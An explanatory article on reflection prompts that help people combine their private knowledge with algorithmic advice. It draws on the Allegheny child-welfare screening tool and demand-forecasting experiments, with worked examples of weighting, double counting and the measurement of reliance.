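# Prompting people to reflect on what a model does not know: effects on the use of algorithmic advice and how to test them

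## What a reflection prompt is and what problem it addresses

A reflection prompt is a message or question, usually a line or two on a screen, that a person sees before deciding what to do with a predictive model's output. It draws their attention to what the model does and does not take into account. Researchers in human–computer interaction and management science study these prompts because people who work with a model often know facts about a case that the model never received, and often cannot tell which facts those are.

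In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, when someone calls the child protection hotline to report suspected neglect, a call screener asks questions, records the allegation and the other members of the household, and then generates a score from 1 to 20. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that the county introduced in August 2016, and it reflects the likelihood that a judge will order a child's removal from the home within two years. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a referral that scores 18 to 20 and involves a child under 16 gets a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number and is investigated by default. Intake supervisors can override that default and regularly do.

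The model uses administrative records on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and births. The screener can open much of the same data, but it runs to hundreds of elements, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of this hotline, describes using them systematically in each case as a challenge. The screener also has the conversation with the caller, which the model lacks. From it, the screener may learn that the caller saw the child locked out of the house, that she is only repeating what a neighbor told her, or that a grandmother moved in last week.

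The line between the two bodies of information can be hard to find, and it can change when the model is updated. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the first version of the model did not use the allegation in the call. The second version, introduced in late 2018, added the allegation as a predictor and dropped public benefit records. A screener who had correctly learned in 2017 that the score left out the allegation would have been wrong two years later, and might have kept adjusting for the allegation when the score already included it.

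Screeners can evidently feel informed about a model's sources without knowing whether it uses a particular fact. In a February 2017 survey, summarized in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), 89 percent of screeners said they understood the content of the data sources. But by the county's account, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which drew on later interviews, found that screeners did not know which data points the tool used, and that staff re-ran it with slightly altered data to find out.

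### Shared and private information

Algorithmic advice is a prediction or recommendation from a model that a person may follow, adjust or ignore. Examples include the hotline score and the default to investigate.

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) use three variables to describe the information problem in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the set of features that the model uses to predict it, and *Z* is everything else that influences *Y* but is unavailable to the model. Machine learning researchers call *Z* the unobservables, which is slightly misleading because a person may observe some of them. Shared information is the part of *X* that the person also has, and private information is the part of *Z* that the person has and that helps to predict *Y*. The remaining information is the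 part of *Z* that nobody has and the part of *X* that the person never looks at, which is the reason for wanting the model's advice.

The condition that private information must help to predict the outcome matters because a fact can be missing from the model's inputs and still add almost nothing, if correlated inputs already carry its signal. Suppose a caller mentions that the father drinks. The model has no field for drinking, but it does have jail bookings, earlier referrals and past use of behavioral health services, and in many families these will already have raised the score. A screener who sees a high score and raises her estimate again because of the drinking counts the same evidence twice. This is a form of what economists call correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if each piece were independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework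 for Human–AI Collaboration*, include it in a formal model of a person who combines private information with an AI recommendation. Holstein and colleagues point out that a fact is often unobservable because no dataset contains it, and then nobody can test whether it adds anything.

Joint accuracy is the accuracy of the final judgment a person makes after seeing the model's output. Complementarity means that joint accuracy is higher than the accuracy of either the person or the model alone. If a person working alone misses by 10 on average, the model by 8 and the person with the model by 9, the model has helped the person, but the organization would have done better to use the model alone. Holstein and colleagues also use "perceptual complementarity" for a situation in which the person and the model have access to different information. This makes higher joint accuracy possible but doesn't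 guarantee it, because the person still has to combine the two sources well.

### Two opposite errors

A person can err by following the model when she knows better or by overriding it when she doesn't. Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2018), in *People and AI See Things Differently*, attribute both errors to mistaken beliefs about what the machine perceives. Doctors who overestimate how much a diagnostic system perceives may go along with it even when they disagree with the diagnosis. Pilots have placed too little trust in systems with far more sensor data than any human has, which has sometimes led to deadly collisions.

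Much of the research on algorithmic advice instead measures how much people trust algorithms overall. "Algorithm aversion" means too little willingness to use them, and "algorithm appreciation" means a preference for advice from an algorithm over the same advice from a person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical numerical advice, labeled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, and compared how far the two groups moved towards it. This is a sensible way to measure average reliance, but the average can look right even when a person often relies on algorithms too much in some cases and too little in others. A message that shifts the average cannot correct both errors.

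Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Take 100 referrals on which the screener's own view and the score point in opposite directions. In 40 of them the caller supplied something decisive that the records lack, and the screener is right. In the other 60 the call added nothing, and the score is right. If she always follows the score she makes 40 mistakes, and if she never follows it she makes 60. Following it in a random half of the cases gives about 50. So a training course with the message "trust the model more" can at best bring her down to 40, and it gets there by having her give up every case in which she knew better. "Trust it less" takes her towards 60. To get below 40 she has to follow the score in some cases and override it in others, and choose between them by what she heard on the phone. This is selective reliance, and a reflection prompt is an attempt to produce it. (A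 general push is not worthless. Someone who overrides the score nearly every time would gain from one. It just runs out of benefit at 40.)

Papers on such interventions often use the term "debiasing", which means reducing a systematic error by changing how people receive information or make judgments. The bias that reflection prompts address is a habit in how people combine their own prediction with an algorithm's, not the racial disparities or skewed training data that the word more often brings to mind in child welfare. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that the habit is to average the two predictions with the same weights in every case, whether or not the person has valuable private information. Constant weighting would cause both too much adherence to the algorithm where private information is valuable and too little where it is not.

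Someone might behave like this for two reasons, which call for different prompts. She may not know which facts the model already has, in which case a steady compromise is fairly reasonable and telling her should help. Or she may know and still split the difference out of habit. A list of the model's inputs would then tell her nothing new, so the prompt has to change how she makes the judgment.

### Forms a prompt can take

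Designers must decide how often the prompt appears. Holstein and colleagues, who had people estimate house prices with the help of a model, compared a single notice at the start with the same notice followed by a reminder at every house. A single notice takes little time to read, but people may forget the details and remember only that the model lacks some information. A reminder in every case shows people what specific information is missing as they make each decision. But they may stop noticing it, especially in an office like the Allegheny hotline, where staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day.

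A prompt can list what the model uses or what it lacks. Listing the inputs without explaining how the model uses them is called feature transparency. The designer can copy this list from the model's documentation and be sure it is complete, but the reader must then work out what is missing. That is hard to do with a caller's story fresh in mind and more than 100 predictive factors per child, as in the Allegheny tool. A list of gaps spares her that work, but the model lacks nearly all information about the world, so someone must guess which gaps matter. Holstein and colleagues could name exactly three because they had deliberately removed three features from their model. A list of gaps is also one-sided. The researchers worry about "overshooting", where the reader takes the list as a reason to distrust the model altogether and the prompt becomes another version of "trust it less".

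The prompt may be worded as a statement or a question. In the house price study, the message listed the missing features and added, "You may want to take this into consideration as you make your own prediction." It did not say whether to go up or down, or by how much. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* instead asks people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information they have and it does not use. This request is much narrower, and a person with nothing to add can answer zero, which is hard to do when asked for a whole new forecast. In that proposal, the answer goes back into the algorithm as an input, so the person no longer makes the final judgment, but an interface could ask the same question of someone who does.

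Questions can worsen judgment when private information is hard to put into words. A screener may notice something in a caller's voice that she cannot describe. Holstein and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who had to spell out their criteria shifted towards ones that were easy to state but less reliable. They also worry about drawing attention to impressions at all, because some impressions are unreliable. A physician may read a patient's emotional state well when the two share a background and badly when they do not, but a prompt to consider it would be the same in both cases.

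Reflection prompts also differ in when they appear. If the prompt comes before the advice, the person can consider what she knows without being influenced by the model's number, though she can't yet know whether those facts will matter. If it comes after the advice, or beside it as in the house price study, she has a specific number to adjust, but she may start from that number and look for reasons to stay near it. At the hotline, the obvious place for an early prompt is between the end of the call and the click that generates the score.

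### Explanations, accuracy figures and confidence displays

Interfaces offer people several other kinds of information about a model, but these do not serve the same purpose as a reflection prompt. An explanation of a prediction shows how the inputs led to the output. For example, it might show that two earlier referrals raised a score and the absence of any jail record lowered it. All of this concerns *X*. A reader might work out what the model lacks from an explanation, but only if it covers every input. If it shows only the few inputs with the most weight, she cannot tell whether the model never received a fact that isn't shown or received it and gave it little weight.

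Accuracy figures describe a model's record over many cases. For the second version of the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues report an area under the curve of about 76 percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen referral that ended in removal has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. This figure is useful for deciding how much to rely on the tool in general, but it is the same for every call, so the screener cannot use it to decide whether to treat one call differently from another.

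Confidence displays vary from case to case, but the model also computes its confidence from *X*. Two families with identical records and the same type of allegation therefore get the same score and the same confidence value, even if one caller watched the events through a window and the other is repeating gossip. Low confidence suggests that the records leave much uncertain and that private information could matter. But no calculation on the records can show whether the screener has any such information on a particular call.

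Cognitive forcing, by contrast, is a step in the interface that makes people think or wait before they can accept advice, for instance by having them enter their own answer first. It need not mention information at all.

### Language-model assistants

Everything so far assumes a model with fixed inputs, which a designer can list once and update when a new version comes out. No such list exists for a general assistant built on a language model. The information available to the assistant depends on what the user has typed or pasted, which files or mailboxes she has connected, and whether the software carries anything over from earlier conversations. The boundary between shared and private information therefore differs between users and between questions from the same user, and it can shift during a conversation. The user may also struggle to keep track of it. She may forget that she never mentioned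 a fact that seems obvious to her, or assume that the assistant has drawn on a long document when its answer rests on two pages of it. Nor can she list what the model absorbed in training. A prompt written in advance can therefore only be general ("what have you left out?"), unless the software assembles one on the spot from a record of what it has opened. A call screener cannot type the caller's tone of voice into the risk model, so she has to adjust the score in her own head, whereas the user of an assistant can often supply the missing fact and ask again. A prompt that led her to do so would improve the advice before she had to decide how much weight to give it.

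## When private information should change the weight given to a model

How far a person should depart from a model's prediction in a given case depends on the value of her private information in that case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong define this value in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their setup, the outcome depends on both shared and private features, but the algorithm uses only the shared ones. The value of private information in a case is the expected outcome given both kinds of feature, minus the algorithm's prediction.

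This value is in the units of the outcome and can be negative. If it is +75, the best available answer is 75 above the model's figure. If it is near zero, the person should keep the model's figure, however much she has learned about the case. A shop's buyer may know a new product in detail, but if everything she knows is ordinary for products of that type, she has no reason to change the forecast.

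### One weight for every case

The task in their experiments is to predict demand for products, and their equation is

outcome = 131 + 1.6 × shared + 0.75 × private.

Suppose the shared number summarizes a product's past sales and the private number summarizes what the buyer has heard about local events. For two products the shared number is 50, so the model predicts 131 + 80 = 211 for both. The private number is 100 in case A and 4 in case B. The buyer makes a first estimate before she sees the model's prediction. The first estimates below are invented, and each is 30 away from the best answer.

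| | Case A (private = 100) | Case B (private = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 211 | 211 |
| Value of private information | 75 | 3 |
| Best answer | 286 | 214 |
| Buyer's first estimate | 256 | 244 |
| Half-and-half average | 233.5 (misses by 52.5) | 227.5 (misses by 13.5) |
| Model's prediction plus 0.6 × private | 271 (misses by 15) | 213.4 (misses by 0.6) |

Under constant weighting, the buyer's final answer is always the same blend:

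final answer = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × model's prediction,

where *w* is the weight on the model and stays fixed from product to product. Half and half means *w* = 0.5. In case A this drags her 22.5 further from the best answer than she was on her own. In case B it helps, but she stops well short of the model's figure, which was almost exactly right.

Giving the model any constant weight increases her miss in case A by more than it reduces her miss in case B, so her best constant policy over the two products is to ignore the model and miss by 30 each time. With case-by-case weighting, she can set *w* to zero in case A and about 0.91 in case B, where she would land on 214 exactly. Her average miss would fall from 30 to 15.

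This is the best selective reliance can do, but the last row of the table has a lower average miss, 7.8. In that row the buyer drops her first estimate and instead adds an allowance for her private information to the model's figure. She does better even though her allowance is wrong (she uses 0.6 where the equation has 0.75).

### Why the best answer can lie outside the interval

Any weight between 0 and 1 puts the final answer between the first estimate and the model's prediction. In case A that interval runs from 211 to 256, but the best answer is 286. To reach it, the buyer would need a weight of about −0.67, which means moving away from the advice after seeing it. The usual measure of weight on advice runs from 0 to 1, so a negative weight does not fit it naturally.

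Both figures are too low. The model's is 75 too low because it leaves out the private number. The buyer's is 30 too low. She adds only 60 for the private number, which is 15 too little, and her estimate from the past sales is 196, which is 15 below the model's 211. In case B, she adds 2.4 for the private number, and her estimate from the past sales is 30.6 too high.

With *m* for the model's prediction, the blend can be rewritten as

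final answer = *m* + (1 − *w*) × (allowance for private information + misreading of shared information).

Putting more weight on the model shrinks both terms in the bracket together, so a buyer cannot reduce her misreading without also losing some of her private knowledge. She can separate the two by starting from the model's figure and adding only the allowance for what she alone knows.

Case A is not unusual either. Suppose someone weighs her private information correctly and errs only in how she uses the shared features, overestimating as often as she underestimates. The best answer then falls outside the interval whenever her private information and her error point in opposite directions, which happens in half of all cases.

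Averaging makes sense when the person's error and the model's error are independent and equally likely to go either way, because one is then often too high while the other is too low, and they partly cancel. If private information were worth about the same in every case, one well-chosen weight would do quite well. A constant weight loses a lot of accuracy when that value varies widely, as it does between the two products here. Online experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong support the hypothesis that people use a constant weight.

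*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves a related point for the case where the person's answer goes back into the algorithm. Asking people for an adjustment gives more accurate predictions than asking for a whole forecast if they make random errors, but makes no difference if they are perfectly consistent. The advantage grows with the random error people make in using public information and shrinks with the random error they make in using private information.

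A simplified calculation gives the same pattern. Let *V* be the variance of the value of private information across cases, *p* the variance of the random error in judging it, and *s* the variance of the random error in handling shared information. An algorithm that has learned how noisy people's answers are will scale them down accordingly. If its input is an adjustment, its mean squared error is *Vp*/(*V* + *p*). If its input is a whole forecast, the error is *V*(*p* + *s*)/(*V* + *p* + *s*), because the handling of shared information adds noise. The two errors are equal when *s* is zero, and the gap widens as *s* grows. When *p* is very large, the person's answer is nearly useless in either form, so it hardly matters whether the question asks for an adjustment or a forecast.

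### Double counting

Unlike the model in the example so far, a model trained on past outcomes usually captures part of the private number's effect. At a minimum, it absorbs the average effect of any information it lacks. If the private number averages 40, it adds 0.75 × 40 = 30 to typical demand, so a trained model's constant will be 161 instead of 131. The model then predicts 241 for both products. In case B, where the private number is 4, it adds only 0.75 × 4 = 3, so the buyer should lower the forecast by 27. A buyer who treats 4 as slightly good news and raises the forecast adjusts it in the wrong direction.

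Correlated inputs carry the problem further, because the model then absorbs part of the missing fact case by case. Let *X* be a feature the model uses and *Z* one that only the person knows, both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcome is

*Y* = *aX* + *bZ*,

and the correlation between *X* and *Z* is *r*, which is positive here. For the hotline caller who mentions that the father drinks, *X* could be a summary of the family's records and *Z* the drinking. The best linear guess at *Z* from the records alone is *rX*. Training therefore gives the model the prediction *aX* + *b*(*rX*), or (*a* + *br*)*X*. The coefficient on the records is larger than their own effect *a*, because the records also stand in for drinking.

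Subtracting this prediction from the outcome leaves the right adjustment:

*b*(*Z* − *rX*).

The person should adjust only for the part of *Z* that cannot be predicted from the records. Adjusting by the full *bZ* counts the predictable part twice.

Take *a* = *b* = 10, *r* = 0.8 and *X* = *Z* = 1. The outcome is 20. The model has no field for *Z* but predicts 18, so the right adjustment is to add 2. A person who correctly believes that drinking adds 10 and that the model has no data on drinking raises the prediction to 28. Her estimate is off by 8, while the model's was off by 2.

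Over many cases, leaving the model's prediction alone gives a mean squared error of *b*²(1 − *r*²), and adjusting it by the full *bZ* gives *b*²*r*². With these numbers, the mean squared error is 36 without the adjustment and 64 with it, so the typical error rises from 6 to 8. The full adjustment increases the error when *r*² exceeds one half, or *r* exceeds about 0.71. Below that point, the adjuster still double counts, but the new part of what she knows outweighs the part she counts twice.

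The harm depends on whether the private fact agrees with the record. If the same caller reports drinking in a family with an average record (*X* = 0, *Z* = 1), the model's prediction includes nothing for drinking, so the full adjustment of 10 is right. If the family's record is bad but the caller can show that the father doesn't drink (*X* = 1, *Z* = −1), the right adjustment is −18, almost twice the full effect. The adjustment should therefore be larger than the full effect when a private fact contradicts the records, and smaller when it agrees with them. People may well do the opposite, since a fact that fits the record feels like confirmation.

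A person who cannot tell what to expect from the records can still reduce her error by always applying only a fraction of the full effect. The best fraction is 1 − *r*², here 0.36, which lowers the mean squared error to about 23. Any fraction below 2(1 − *r*²), here 0.72, is better than not adjusting the model's prediction. So even with overlap, a small adjustment is usually better than none. Without data on *Z*, though, she has to guess *r*.

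A person who knows the model's inputs and avoids the systematic error of double counting can still make the model's predictions worse through random error. Suppose her adjustments are right on average but vary randomly around the correct amount. That random error is then the only error in her final answers, so she improves on the model only if the variance of that error is below *b*²(1 − *r*²). In the example, its standard deviation must be under 6. At a correlation of 0.95, the limit falls to about 3.1 because *Z* then adds little new information. An organization with a record of her past adjustments could estimate how noisy they are and shrink them before applying them. She has no good way to do this herself while working one case at a time.

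### Overlap seen from the person's side

Amin and colleagues study what a model adds to a person's own estimate. They show that, for squared error and a wider family of error measures, the improvement over the person alone equals the marginal value of the AI's information minus a behavioral penalty. The marginal value is what an ideal user would gain from the information, and the penalty reflects how far the person's decisions are from the ideal user's. An ideal user has no penalty, so more information never hurts them. When advice makes someone's decisions worse, the cause must be how they combine it with what they already knew.

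In one of their medical examples, a disease has a prevalence of 0.1 percent, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70 percent of true cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 percent, and two raise it to 83.1 percent if the doctor and the AI rely on independent evidence. But if the AI has repeated the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who mistakes this repetition for independent evidence may treat a patient who is very probably healthy.

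To measure such overlap, they treat the world's evidence as a pool of small, equally informative cues. The person and the AI each have some of these cues, and the overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the person already knows. They then study a person who neglects correlation, weighing the AI's estimate by its accuracy as if all its cues were new.

Suppose a user has 10 cues and the AI has 5, 4 of which she also has, so the overlap is 0.8. With one unit of precision per cue and almost no prior knowledge, her mean squared error without the AI is 0.1. An ideal user would recognize that the two of them have 11 distinct cues and would reduce her error to about 0.091. If she neglects the overlap, she behaves as if they had 15 distinct cues, and her error is about 0.102. That is slightly worse than ignoring the AI, even though it has one cue she lacks.

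Their formulas imply that this can only happen when the overlap is above one half, and then only with a fairly weak AI. In the example, the threshold is 6 cues. If the AI has 10 cues at the same overlap, her error falls to 0.09, lower than either of them achieves alone. As the AI improves further, double counting continues to add to the pair's error, and the AI alone eventually becomes more accurate than the pair. When the overlap is very high, Amin and colleagues find that the assisted person is never the best choice, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

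A reflection prompt can affect only the behavioral penalty. It cannot increase the marginal value of the AI's information, which depends on which cues the person and the AI each have. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap coefficient is roughly stable while the AI draws more evidence from the same pool, but that it can change when the AI gets new kinds of input or when people pay attention to different things. Allegheny County gave its screening model a new kind of input in 2018, when it added the allegation.

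### The shared-information problem in combining forecasts

Forecasters encountered the same problem with crowds before anyone considered it for people and models. The average of many judgments is often accurate because individual errors cancel, but errors from shared information do not. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose a correction, and Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, presents their model in a form that is easy to use with numbers.

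Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Everyone in a large crowd has seen the same sample of flips, half of which were heads. Each person has also seen a private sample of the same size, and these private samples average 70 percent heads. Each person sensibly gives the two samples equal weight, so the crowd's average estimate is 60 percent. Adding more people will not move that average towards 70, because each new person also counts the same shared sample.

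Palley and Soll also ask each person to predict the average of the others' estimates. A person whose private sample showed 70 percent believes that the true rate is about 60. She therefore expects other people's private samples to average 60 and their estimates to average 55. The gap between the crowd's own estimates (60) and its predictions of other people's (55) shows whether the private information supports a higher or lower answer than the crowd's average. The simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, adds this gap once and gives 65. Rilling's version adds it twice, which gives exactly 70 here because the private and shared samples are the same size. In his reanalysis of twelve experimental datasets, his version had a lower error than the simple average in every one.

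A plain average of one person's forecast and one model's forecast has the same defect as a crowd's average. Both forecasts use the shared information but only one uses the private information, so averaging halves the private information's effect. The two-question method may help here too. The buyer could state her own estimate and then guess what the model will predict. In case A, her estimate would be 256 and, if she misreads the past sales the same way both times, her guess would be 196. The misreading cancels out in the difference, leaving 60 as her allowance for private information. Adding this to the model's actual prediction of 211 gives 271, the figure in the last row of the table.

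Whether this also prevents double counting depends on what she thinks the model captures. In the example with the family's records, someone who understands that the records stand in for drinking would guess that the model predicts 18, and the difference from her own estimate of 20 would be the correct adjustment of 2. If she thinks the model can't account for anything without its own field, she would guess 10 and make the full, harmful adjustment of 10. Asking her to guess the model's prediction at least exposes this belief, because she can compare her guess with the actual prediction. If the predictions for families with long records are repeatedly higher than she expects, the model is probably capturing more than she thought.

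### What people make of highlighted features

When an interface names a few features, people can also interpret why it chose those. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that has all the features of a case but shows a person only a few, without a prediction. They call a reader sophisticated if she knows the rule for choosing features and draws conclusions from the choice. A naive reader takes the displayed values at face value and makes her best guess about the rest, as if the features had been chosen arbitrarily.

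In a small example of theirs, the first feature is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may display only one feature. It displays the first when the two add up to an odd number, and the second otherwise. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 1 can deduce that the second is 0, since 1 + 9 is even and the algorithm would then have displayed the second feature. She recovers both values every time. A naive reader who sees the same thing guesses 4.5 for the second feature, and her average squared error over all cases is 10.25. Her error would be 0.25 if the algorithm always displayed the second feature. Replacing 9 with larger odd numbers increases the naive reader's error without limit.

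Milder versions of that rule are common. For independent yes-or-no features, Guo and Spiess show that the best policy for naive readers is to display the values furthest from their averages. When features are correlated, displaying these values can mislead. Suppose an interface highlights a house's ruined kitchen because everything else about the house is ordinary. A sophisticated reader infers that the rest is fine, but a naive reader, who knows that bad kitchens usually come with bad bathrooms, lowers their estimate of the whole house.

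This is why showing more features can make people less accurate. Guo and Spiess ran a simulation with about 1,500 homes from the American Housing Survey and a naive reader. Choosing up to ten features to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It also produced less error than showing all 43 features other than price. The simulated readers update exactly as the model assumes, so the results give little indication of how large the effect would be in people. Guo and Spiess expect real readers to be a mixture of naive and sophisticated. They recommend designing for naive readers, partly because finding the best policy for sophisticated ones is computationally intractable in general.

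When a reflection prompt lists what a model lacks, its designer has to choose which features to include. A sophisticated reader who sees three gaps listed may infer that the designer checked the others and found them unimportant. That inference is reasonable, but it will be wrong if the designer listed whatever came to mind. A naive reader doesn't make this inference, but she may still assume that the prediction does not reflect a listed feature at all, even indirectly. To avoid both mistakes, the designer has to give the reason for the choice along with the list, for instance "these are the facts that past cases suggest the score captures least well".

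### Conditions for a prompt to raise accuracy

A prompt to reflect adds no facts about the case, so it can help only if people already hold private information. The value of that information, beyond what the model has captured, must also be large in some cases and small in others. If it were the same in every case, the developers could add it to the model's constant term and the prompt would be unnecessary.

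For a prompt to help, people must also be misusing that information in a way the prompt can correct. A reminder that the model has no data on local events may greatly change the forecasts of a buyer who has been ignoring those events. The buyer in the table already adjusts for them, but by 0.6 per unit instead of 0.75, and a reminder would not help her decide how much to adjust. A general warning to rely less on the model would at most move her back to her first estimate, which is based on a misreading of past sales. She needs a prompt that gets her to start from the model's figure and adjust it only for information the model lacks.

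People are most likely to go wrong in judging how much of what they know is new. A list of the model's missing inputs may lead them to make the full adjustment *bZ*, which is worse than no adjustment when a fact closely tracks the records. It would be safer to ask whether someone who had read only the records would have been surprised by the fact. People may not answer this well, but the question is at least about *Z* − *rX*, the part of the fact that the records don't predict, which is what the adjustment should be based on.

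A person who uses private information well can still lose the benefit if she also adjusts the model's figure when she has nothing to add. Suppose that in one case out of ten she knows a fact that should change the model's figure by 20 points, and the prompt gets her to use it with a typical error of 8 points. That lowers her mean squared error by 0.1 × (400 − 64) = 33.6. If the prompt also makes her shift the figure in the other nine cases, where the model was right, a shift of just over 6 points in each cancels the gain. The rarer such facts are, the smaller the unnecessary shift needed to cancel it. A prompt can therefore change how people combine their information with the model's without changing accuracy, which is roughly what Holstein and colleagues found with house prices.

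## How changes in weighting and in joint accuracy are measured

Researchers have to measure changes in weighting and in accuracy separately, because a prompt can produce one without the other. For weighting they mostly use weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In case B of the earlier example, the buyer first estimates demand at 244 and the model predicts 211. If she then settles on 227.5, she has moved 16.5 of the 33 units toward the model's prediction, so her weight on advice is 0.5.

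### Faults in the ratio

The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. A buyer who starts at 212, sees 211 and ends at 215 has moved 3 units away from the advice and gets a weight of −3. For one summary, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which estimates how much people rely on different sources of advice, drops every round in which the advice and the first estimate are less than five units apart, then averages the remaining ratios. Its main method fits a single weight to all rounds by least squares. Without further constraints, this gives a weighted average of the ratios in which each counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first estimate, so a round with a gap of 33 counts 1,089 times as much as a round with a gap of 1.

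Dropping cases with small gaps discards useful information as well as noise. Suppose the buyer's first estimate in case A had been exactly 211, because she added 60 for local events but read the past sales 60 too low. The model's 211 rests on past sales alone, so their agreement is a sign that she misread the sales. She should raise her estimate to 271, but no weight on the model's advice can describe that change.

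Many studies also trim the ratio to between 0 and 1. In the original case A, the buyer starts at 256, the model predicts 211, and she adds her allowance of 60 to the model's figure to reach 271. Her weight is 15/(−45), or −0.33. Trimming changes it to 0, the weight of someone who ignored the model, even though she used the model's figure in full and halved her error. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many weights fall outside this range and repeating the analysis without trimming.

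The formula also requires a first estimate, and asking for one changes the task. Having people enter a number before they see the advice is a common form of cognitive forcing, so a study that collects first estimates from everyone gives its control group a mild treatment. People may also be reluctant to change a number once they have typed it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyze an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group answered first and revised after seeing the model's recommendation, and the other saw the recommendation from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between them. Guo and colleagues see reason to reconsider that finding because the best score each group could have reached was different. To check whether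 asking for first estimates alters the prompt's effect on final answers, a study can ask only a random half of each group for them and compare the effect between the halves.

### Selective reliance as an interaction

An average weight hides selective reliance, as these invented weights for three groups show:

| | Private information worth little | Private information worth a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
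| No prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Rely on the model less" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Prompt that works as intended | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A study that compared averages would report a clear effect for the second group and none for the third. The quantity that matters is the interaction between the prompt and the value of private information, which is *b*₃ in the regression

weight = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × prompt + *b*₂ × high value + *b*₃ × (prompt × high value).

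It is the prompt's effect in high-value cases minus its effect in low-value cases. This difference is 0 for the second group and (0.30 − 0.50) − (0.70 − 0.50) = −0.40 for the third.

Testing for selectivity requires comparing the prompt's effects in the two kinds of case directly. A significant effect in only one kind does not show that the effects differ. Suppose the prompt lowers the weight by 0.12 in high-value cases and by 0.08 in low-value cases, each with a standard error of 0.05. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the estimates are independent, so these results are not evidence of selectivity.

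For this test, researchers need to know how valuable the private information is in each case, and they should determine this before looking at anyone's answers. In a laboratory task, they can calculate it from the equation that generates the outcomes. Cases where the private information is vivid but should not change the prediction count as low-value.

### Regressing judgments on the model's output and the private facts

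Another method doesn't need first estimates. The researcher regresses people's final answers on the model's output and the private features, then compares the coefficients with the correct ones. In the demand task, the correct coefficients are 1 on the model's prediction and 0.75 on the private number. A buyer who starts from the model's figure and adds her own allowance has coefficients of 1 and 0.6. If she instead averages the model's figure and her first estimate, her coefficient on the private number drops to 0.3. This method is also fair to the ideal buyer, because she uses the same two coefficients for every product, even though her weight on advice is −0.67 in case A and 0.91 in case B.

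The same equation can show double counting. In the example of the father who drinks, the model predicts 18*X* and the outcome is 10*X* + 10*Z*. The correct coefficients are therefore 10 on the drinking and 10/18, or about 0.56, on the model's output. Someone who double counts uses the correct coefficient on the drinking but leaves the coefficient on the model's output at 1.

A prompt that works should bring the coefficients closer to the correct ones. A rise in the coefficient on private information is weak evidence by itself, because the coefficient also rises when people simply move back towards their first estimates.

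The residual is the part of a person's answers that the regression cannot explain. A smaller residual means that the answers are more predictable from the variables in the equation, which doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Suppose the private information in the demand task typically changes the correct answer by 30 units, up or down. A buyer who always copies the model's figure has a residual of zero but typically misses by 30 units. If another buyer uses the private information correctly but makes random errors of about 10 units, her residual and her typical miss are both about 10.

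The residual can also contain knowledge. A screener's estimates may depend on a caller's tone of voice, which nobody recorded. A prompt that lists three specific gaps might lead her to attend to those and stop listening for anything else. Her residual would then shrink, but her predictions could get worse. The researcher can test whether the residuals contain more than noise by checking whether they help to predict the actual outcomes after controlling for the model's output and the recorded private facts.

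### Yes/no decisions

When the decision is yes or no, people can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count how often they switch. In the earlier example, the screener and the score disagree on 100 referrals, and the score is right in 60 and she is right in 40. Suppose she follows the score in 70 of them, correctly in 50 and wrongly in 20. Her rate of correct following is 50 of the 60 cases where the score is right, or 83 percent. Her rate of correct overriding is 20 of the 40 cases where she is right, or 50 percent. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework by Schemmer and colleagues that calls the first rate relative AI reliance, the proportion of wrong first decisions that people switch to match a correct recommendation, and the second relative self-reliance.

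Telling people to trust the score more will raise the first rate and lower the second, whereas a reflection prompt would ideally raise both.

Both rates judge a decision by how the case turned out. If the score is 80 percent likely to be right given everything the screener can know, she should follow it. She will still be wrong one time in five, and each of those cases will count as a failure to override, so no one could reach 100 percent. Guo and colleagues describe a related contradiction in published work. When people assisted by an AI do better than unassisted people but worse than the AI, they seem to follow it too little. Yet researchers who sort the errors by outcome often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people follow the AI too much.

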